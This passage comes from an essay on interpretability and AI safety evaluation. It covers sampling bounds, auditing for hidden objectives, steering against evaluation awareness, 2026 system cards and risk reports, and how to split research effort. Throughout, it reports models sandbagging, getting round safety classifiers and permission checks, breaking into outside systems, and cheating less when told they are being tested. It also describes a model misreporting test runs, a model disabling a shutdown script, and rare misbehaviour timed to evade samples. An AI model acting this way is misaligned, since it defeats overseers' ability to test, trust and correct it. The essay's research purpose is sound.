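Improving the recall would hardly help, because perfect recall would add only two true flags to the 10,000. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would leave only about 100 false alarms, few enough for researchers to run careful experiments on each. A second labeller with the same error rates would have a similar effect if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, since keeping only the features that both flagged would leave about six true flags and 100 false ones. However, two language models that read the same example passages would probably share many of their mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

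Recall matters much more for a claim that nothing dangerous remains. If a labeller has an independent 80 per cent chance of flagging each dangerous feature, its chance of catching all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. Adding the second labeller lowers this chance, because it also discards some true flags. A single labeller would need a recall of about 99.5 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of catching all ten. A labeller that is a good source of leads can therefore still provide very weak evidence that no dangerous features remain.

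### What a known mechanism predicts

A test result describes what a model did on the inputs tested. A correct account of the mechanism also lets researchers predict what the model will do on other inputs, including ones unlike anything in the test set. Researchers have used such accounts to predict failures, which are what a safety team most wants to anticipate. The IOI team predicted failures on prompts that repeat "Mary", and Gurnee and colleagues predicted failures on text with a stray "@@".

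In the case of the hidden word "bomb", the attribution graph suggested that starting a new sentence helps trigger Haiku's refusal. If so, prompts that discourage the model from ending its sentences should get more out of it before it refuses. A team that knew this could test such prompts before release, whereas testers without the explanation might never think of punctuation. This is the strongest argument for deep case studies, because knowing a mechanism can lead testers to a small set of unlikely inputs.

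The same explanation is not evidence about whether the model would sabotage a user's code. A complete account of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit also doesn't explain what the other 118 heads do. Researchers have to choose a behaviour before they can study it, so harms that nobody has imagined are the least likely to get a case study.

Studying one circuit in depth has limits even for the chosen behaviour, because backup heads can provide another route to the output, and ablating the circuit may damage unrelated tasks almost as much as the task it was identified for. Compact proofs allow for whatever an explanation leaves out, but so far only in toy models. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A polished account of one mechanism also makes it easy to forget how much of the model it leaves out.

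### A worked example: a clean random sample

Random sampling can support a limited claim of absence without any explanation. Again, the numbers are illustrative. If a model fails on a proportion $p$ of cases, the chance that $n$ random cases include no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

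$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 cases without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 1 per cent, and 3,000 suggest a rate below 0.1 per cent. Even at 0.1 per cent, a model that handles 10 million conversations would fail in 10,000 of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives a real example. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) To check whether the model was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, on tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic drew 500 random transcripts from chemical and biological tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. An AI grader rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the formula, obvious sandbagging probably affects less than 0.6 per cent of the chemical and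 biological transcripts and less than 1 per cent of the cybersecurity transcripts.

The word "obvious" matters because the formula assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only a fraction $r$ of them, the bound rises to about $3/(rn)$, and nobody knows $r$ for sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text. Anthropic also reports that in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 got round safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched subagents with such checks disabled. A random sample of 500 completions would have at most a 5 per cent chance of including one of these cases. Ruling out a rate of 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 completions with no such cases.

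The bound also applies only to the distribution that the sample came from. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs of one test environment. Adding a single line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7 per cent. The same line changed the previous model's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Sampling only the version with the extra line would therefore underestimate the cheating in the version without it, however large the sample. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

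The experiment is also a reason to be careful with graders. At first, peralice thought some of the flagged runs elsewhere in the benchmark were false alarms, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. On closer inspection, the numbers in the code differed from those the model had reported.

A search meant to cover every relevant transcript can still miss some. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the model might have had internet access. The search left out a set of transcripts that met the same criterion, and Anthropic found a fourth incident when it reviewed them in August.

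A model could also evade detection in a sample by deliberately misbehaving very rarely. To test for this ability, Anthropic asked models to perform a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, about 1 per cent of the time. Mythos 5.1 sometimes performed the action when the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making random choices. Without such help, it never did so in 4,000 samples per setting. This is mildly reassuring, because the strategy requires some source of randomness. But the model erred towards acting too rarely, which Anthropic notes would make such behaviour harder to catch with a fixed number of tests.

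### The hidden-objective auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks, who had earlier led the work on sparse feature circuits, and others at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a harmful objective deliberately trained into a model. One team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits the biases of reward models and conceals why. Four other teams then investigated it without knowing the objective.

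Three of the four teams found the model's objective, using sparse-autoencoder features, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could converse with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find it.

The auditors did all of this without a near-complete circuit. They had to establish that the model had an objective and that it explained a set of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to recipes. A feature label or a strange answer could suggest the objective, and the training documents could confirm it. A full account of how the model recognises a recipe and comes to add chocolate would have taken far longer without making the conclusion much more certain.

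The game is also useful for judging searches that find nothing. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model has a hidden objective. If a search would find such an objective 75 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, an unsuccessful search lowers the suspicion to just under 3 per cent:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.25}{0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.9} \approx 0.027$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later had AI auditors examine the same model with natural language autoencoders but without its training data, and the auditors succeeded at most 15 per cent of the time. If auditors with that success rate found nothing, the suspicion would drop only from 10 to about 9 per cent. Four teams are too few to establish a success rate of 75 per cent, and a planted objective may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. But without some estimate of how often a search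 succeeds, failing to find an objective can't support a claim that there isn't one.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had also become much better at recognising tests. It might have behaved well in general or only when it recognised a test, and more tests of the same kind couldn't show which.

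Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic investigated this by changing the model's activations during the tests. They subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, which is a direction in the activations that represents the situation being a test. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8 per cent.

This is probably the clearest case so far of internal evidence changing the interpretation of a safety test. The team needed only one direction and a before-and-after comparison. They didn't have to trace a circuit showing which heads detect a test or how the detection leads to better behaviour.

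This result supports the claim that the 0 per cent rate was at least partly due to the model recognising the tests, but it doesn't show that the model misbehaves 8 per cent of the time in ordinary use. Steering reduced the model's awareness of being tested without fully removing it, so the rate without any awareness might be higher. Adding or subtracting a large vector can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to tests, in which case the true rate might be lower. One way to check for this is to subtract random vectors of the same size.

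The same direction may also represent something like "this situation is morally suspicious". Subtracting it would then remove some of the model's caution along with its awareness of the test. Controls with random vectors can't rule this out. Researchers would have to examine what activates the direction in ordinary conversations and which later components use it. This is a good use for a deeper study, which could stop well short of tracing a complete circuit.

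### System cards in 2026

Anthropic has since regularly included such measurements in its system cards. For Mythos Preview, it measured the model's unspoken awareness of being tested and inhibited the internal representations of that awareness. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

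For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder and had it read transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. The investigator looked for places where the descriptions of the model's activations differed from what the model had said or done. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in its test runs. It could not run code in that conversation, and the descriptions referred to an invented experiment. In another, the model handled a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user well, while the descriptions referred to a graded exercise that neither side had mentioned.

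In other cases, the model left out a caveat it seemed to consider important, or deliberated about a harmful action it seemed to have already decided on. Anthropic judged that these patterns matched those in earlier models and did not indicate a significant misalignment problem.

The first example is convincing mainly because the transcript proves that the model couldn't have run the game. The autoencoder adds some evidence that the model represented the claim as false, which would make the claim a fabrication rather than a slip. The interpretation that the model had "already decided" to do something harmful is much less secure because it has no such outside check. The investigator read only flagged transcripts, mostly from an early snapshot of the model, so its findings can show that a pattern occurs but not how often it occurs in the released version.

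The card for Mythos 5.2 gives rates. The main figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is the share of audit transcripts that scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness. It was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 36 for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and an AI judge assigned the score. A 6 means the internal readouts connect the awareness to a particular choice the model made.

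As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, if it did either. A judge that reads descriptions of activations can find that awareness and a choice appear together, but showing that one caused the other takes an intervention like the one on Sonnet 4.5. Running that intervention on even a random subset of the 43 per cent would help readers judge how much to discount the audit's results. This would combine a broad survey with a few deeper tests, without requiring anyone to map how the model recognises a test.

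### Risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that the chance of its models causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. An early 2026 report lists exploratory interpretability investigations as one of several reasons to think that the model couldn't have undermined its own alignment assessment. The other reasons include exercises with deliberately misaligned models and the model's limited reliability on complex tasks.

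Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August sets out eight main claims about misalignment. The nearest to a claim that nothing harmful is present is that severe misalignment which affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and which nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four arguments support it:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models
- Experience with training processes that researchers designed to produce misalignment
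- The particular training processes behind the current models
- The results of the alignment assessment

None of the four is a list of every feature or a near-complete circuit. Anthropic combines several weaker arguments, which is reasonable as long as they don't all fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could be such a reason, because if models behave well when they recognise tests, both the assessments of current models and the record of earlier ones would look better than they should. The limitations Anthropic lists in the report include harmful behaviour that appears only in certain contexts and the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes. Internal measurements are valuable because they can test an assumption that several of the arguments share.

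So far, though, events outside Anthropic's planned tests of model internals have changed its overall judgement more than the tests have. In September, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check the internal evidence. In October, METR, an independent evaluator, published an assessment of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their assessment as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but they say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.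 Reviewers who see only the report can judge whether its conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but they can't repeat a steering experiment or draw their own sample of transcripts. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms for future reviews.

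## Dividing effort between depth and breadth

Researchers could steer Sonnet 4.5 with a single direction in its activations, whereas five people worked on the IOI circuit and left parts of it unexplained. Researchers disagree about what such cases imply for someone with a fixed budget. Two posts from December 2025, one by a researcher at OpenAI and one by a team at Google DeepMind, set out the main positions.

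### Full explanations of small cases

Leo Gao, whose team trained the weight-sparse transformers, argues for depth in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post that gives a personal view, not OpenAI's. Gao expects future AI systems to differ a lot from current ones, so knowledge that applies only to current models will go out of date. Gao argues that developers who understand why a safety method works, rather than having found it by trial and error, have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

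Gao also thinks a detailed explanation can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is scheming (hiding its real goals while appearing to cooperate). Each behavioural experiment rules out a few possibilities, just as each value a program prints tells the programmer a little. A detailed explanation is more like a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and often reveals that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

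Researchers can measure progress towards such explanations by replacing a feature's activations with the values its written explanation predicts and checking whether the model still performs well, or by applying causal scrubbing to a circuit. According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they use weaker tests and have plenty of room to improve. But a team that adopts a stricter test will probably report results that look no better than the last ones, so Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

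A score of zero could also mean that full understanding is impossible, and Gao admits that it may be. The plan is to build a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2, and use the patterns that recur in it to do the same for GPT-2. This plan depends on findings carrying over from one model to the next. So far, the roles of components have carried over better than the exact components or connections.

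A commenter on the post replied that full understanding is unattainable in any sense. No person can hold all of a large model's detail in mind. A person also can't answer even one question about the model with certainty, however long they study it, because they would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. A more modest hope is that explanations will be much more reliable than simpler methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but found that self-repair and negative heads make it hard in practice. The commenter still wants researchers to pursue most of these projects, partly because they may apply to very different future systems, so the disagreement with the post is more about what to promise than which projects to fund.

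Another commenter supported Gao by arguing that if developers train a model until a deception detector stops flagging it, the model may learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. A good enough explanation of the deception would let them find and correct its cause. This is a strong reason to study some behaviours closely, which doesn't require understanding the whole model.

### Useful answers from partial understanding

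Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain why the team changed course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including their own, and think the field's useful results came from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". They regard reverse-engineering as one bet among several and don't want it to stop. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda said more bluntly that pursuing near-complete understanding was useless for the work on Sonnet 4.5.

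The team recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers then find a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, and training simple classifiers on activations, and develop more complicated ones only if these fail. Curiosity-driven exploration is fine, but the team tries to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything testable.

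One of their investigations shows why the order matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that requesting the next one would shut down the system. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the team read the model's reasoning, they found that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or let the shutdown happen. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Tracing a circuit to learn this would have taken much more work. However, another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

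In the first half of 2024, the team mainly tried to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, and Nanda doubts that they learned much. They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. They had expected classifiers built on the features to outperform ordinary classifiers on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, though simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. A large dictionary of features is therefore most useful at the start of an investigation.

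Yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that this approach favors whatever method beats a baseline. Methods that use a model's internals require more resources than prompting but are judged by the same score. If that score decides which projects continue, researchers will drop projects that teach them something about the model but lose to prompting, and keep projects that win without explaining anything. The essay's example is natural language autoencoders. Nobody can trace a passage of their text to a particular part of the activation, and the text may describe reasoning that never took place.

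The DeepMind post partly answers this, because a proxy task can test understanding. For example, a researcher might have to predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a behaviour, or the effect of an intervention. A fluent but false explanation should fail such a test. The time limit is harder to defend, since two weeks is far too short for a study like the IOI one. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and say their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. They argue only that the next researcher to join the field should probably be a pragmatist, since most researchers already prefer to follow their curiosity.

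The DeepMind team's main example also came from a group that works somewhat differently. The DeepMind team itself says that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic mostly explores an interesting behaviour until it understands it, and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. The Sonnet 4.5 result is therefore good evidence that simple methods and partial understanding are useful, but weaker evidence for choosing a proxy task first.

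### Compromises between the two

Anthropic's attribution graphs are a middle course between depth and breadth. Gao counts them as ambitious work that gives up some rigour to reach the largest models. In a 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compared the long-term aim to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and hoped that researchers would achieve this before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

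*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), written in reply to both December posts, proposes training AI assistants to do the interpreting. In its main example, one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a second network must predict the model's behaviour from that list alone. After further training, the second network also answers people's questions. More data and computing power should improve the assistant, but they wouldn't improve a person reading graphs. The drawback is that most of the understanding would be inside the assistant. Good predictions wouldn't prove that the concepts mean what their names suggest, just as accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder's text is true.

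A more recent proposal could change how much work either kind of study takes. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were when the architecture included later improvements and the size and training data stayed the same. Even the neuron that responds to cats and cars may have a single meaning, since Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. If this is right, researchers could skip the feature dictionary and have AI agents run experiments directly on neurons, at a scale that would make a broad survey much deeper.

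*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage of the essay in *MIT Technology Review*, also reports two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models. The essay is subtitled a working hypothesis. Basing a whole budget on it would be risky, but a team could test it with fairly little effort by trying to explain a random sample of neurons in the model it cares about.

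### Doubts about hand-picked cases

Since at least 2023, critics have complained that researchers choose tasks whose algorithm a person can already guess and present the examples that work best. Developers use neural networks because nobody can write a program for most of what the networks do.

The rule in the IOI paper, which is to strike out repeated names and choose the one left, fails on some ordinary sentences about giving. Suppose Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and the model must predict whom Bob gives roller skates to. "Bob" and "Charlie" both occur twice, so the rule yields "Alice", but GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie".

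In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) object more broadly to the field. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns instead of tracing every molecule or neuron. Because a leading model's weights fill terabytes, they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to an explanation short enough for a person to use. A short explanation would also omit the edge cases, where the safety risks often are. They point out that the Chinchilla study took months of intensive work and produced only a partial explanation. They would cut funding for mechanistic work and instead study representations, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that researchers can detect and adjust without tracing a circuit.

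Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to several such arguments. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on studying. Potts also credits the discovery of induction heads with helping researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. But Potts concedes that interpretability had not come close to delivering safety benefits by August 2025. When an update made GPT-4o extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, and nobody is publicly known to have used circuit analysis.

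The point about edge cases applies less to the best deep studies than to broad labels. Gurnee and colleagues discovered that "@@" disrupts line breaking by studying the mechanism closely, and a one-line label for a counting feature would not have suggested it. The argument for working with representations has held up better. Steering Sonnet 4.5 was work of this kind, done a few months after Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended it. Some critics have also softened. *High level approaches to rigor in interpretability* (2025), written by someone with a reputation as a sceptic, describes much early work as "just-so stories" but reports an improvement.

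Potts advises anyone whose livelihood depends on judging a model's risks to rely, in the near term, on a huge amount of adversarial behavioural testing by large and varied teams of people and AIs. Potts also recommends a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because behavioural tests will eventually break down as the stakes rise. Gao and the DeepMind team could probably both accept this advice, but it leaves open how to divide the interpretability money between deep case studies and broad coverage.

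### Surveying first

One way to divide effort is to survey a model broadly and then study whatever looks odd. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, describes a similar sequence, in which researchers generate hypotheses with methods that don't require choosing a concept in advance, then test them with targeted experiments. This suits an auditor who doesn't know what might be wrong, and it uses feature dictionaries to find things to investigate, which is what they do best.

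Surveying millions of features is risky because it will always turn up something odd. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues warn that sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

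A team can therefore run its survey on an untrained copy of the model. If the copy yields about as many convincing anomalies as the real model, the anomalies aren't worth studying. The team can also have colleagues plant a few oddities in a test model, as in the auditing game, and count how many the survey finds. Another sign of failure is that the close studies keep confirming problems someone had already noticed by reading transcripts. The survey may then be accurate, but it doesn't add enough to justify the effort.

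### Using deep studies to calibrate tools

Another plan is to explain a few behaviours thoroughly and use them to measure how often an automated tool is right. Goodfire, an interpretability company, set up such a test in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which applies Anthropic's graph method to a mechanism that researchers already understood. Researchers can reuse a good deep study in many of these tests, so the months spent on it are easier to justify. They also learn from the tests which kinds of mistake to look for.

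The plan fails if accuracy on the known cases doesn't predict accuracy elsewhere. A team can check this by holding back one or two of its deep studies until it has finished adjusting the tool, then testing the tool on them. Gemini's results with HyVE were much better on small transformers than on Llama, which suggests that accuracy may not carry over. Calibration will usually be too optimistic, since it can only use behaviours that people managed to explain. Choosing some behaviours at random, and counting the ones nobody could explain, would give a less biased estimate. If a tool also produces confident explanations of those unexplained behaviours, the team should test these explanations especially hard.

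### Saving depth for costly errors

A third option is to accept shallow evidence for most behaviours and study closely only those where a mistake would do serious harm. ARC's research aims for an extreme version of this. ARC wants to use the algorithm a model has learned to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically, even if no test has ever produced such a failure. But this goal is still far away, since nobody fully understands even the small networks in ARC's own collection.

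This plan depends on choosing the right behaviours. If serious incidents keep coming from behaviours that were not on the list, the team needs a broader survey more than it needs better explanations. The plan also fails if the deep studies never affect a decision. Before starting one, the team should write down which results would delay a release or change the training. If none would, it should spend the money elsewhere, even if the mechanism is interesting.

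### An illustrative budget

A small example shows how the balance depends on the price of a deep study. All the numbers are invented. A team has 100 working days and wants to explain as many suspicious behaviours as it can. Surveying one behaviour takes half a day, one in 20 looks suspicious enough to study, and a deep study takes $c$ days. If the team studies everything that its survey flags, the number of behaviours it can survey is

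$$n = \frac{100}{0.5 + 0.05\,c}$$

and the number of deep studies is $n/20$.

| Days per deep study | Behaviours surveyed | Deep studies | Days on the survey | Days on deep studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 160 | 8 | 80 | 20 |

When agents reduce the effort each deep study takes, the team does more studies but devotes less of its total effort to them. A 16-fold reduction only quadruples the number of studies, because the team runs short of behaviours worth studying. Even if the studies took no effort, it could do only ten. Once the team is short of behaviours to study, a faster or more accurate survey would help more than a better agent.

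The answer changes if the team has a fixed list of, say, 60 behaviours. Surveying them all takes 30 days and flags three. In the remaining 70 days, the team can finish only one study if each takes 40 days. If each takes 2.5 days, the team can study all three in 7.5 days and use the other 62.5 for 25 studies of behaviours the survey didn't flag, which would show how much the survey misses. If each study took 1.5 days, the team could study all 60 behaviours in 90 days and skip the survey.

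The time counted for each study has to include checking. Suppose an agent takes 2.5 days per study but gets only 60 per cent of its explanations right. Eight studies would give about five correct explanations and three wrong ones, and the team couldn't tell which were which. If a person needs another 7.5 days to test each explanation properly, each study takes 10 days in total, and the team is back to five studies and an even split between depth and breadth.

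The calculation also treats every behaviour as equally important. If one behaviour is so dangerous that people need to study it for 40 days regardless of what the agents can do, the team should set that time aside first. The other 60 days would then cover a survey of 60 behaviours and three further studies at 10 days each.
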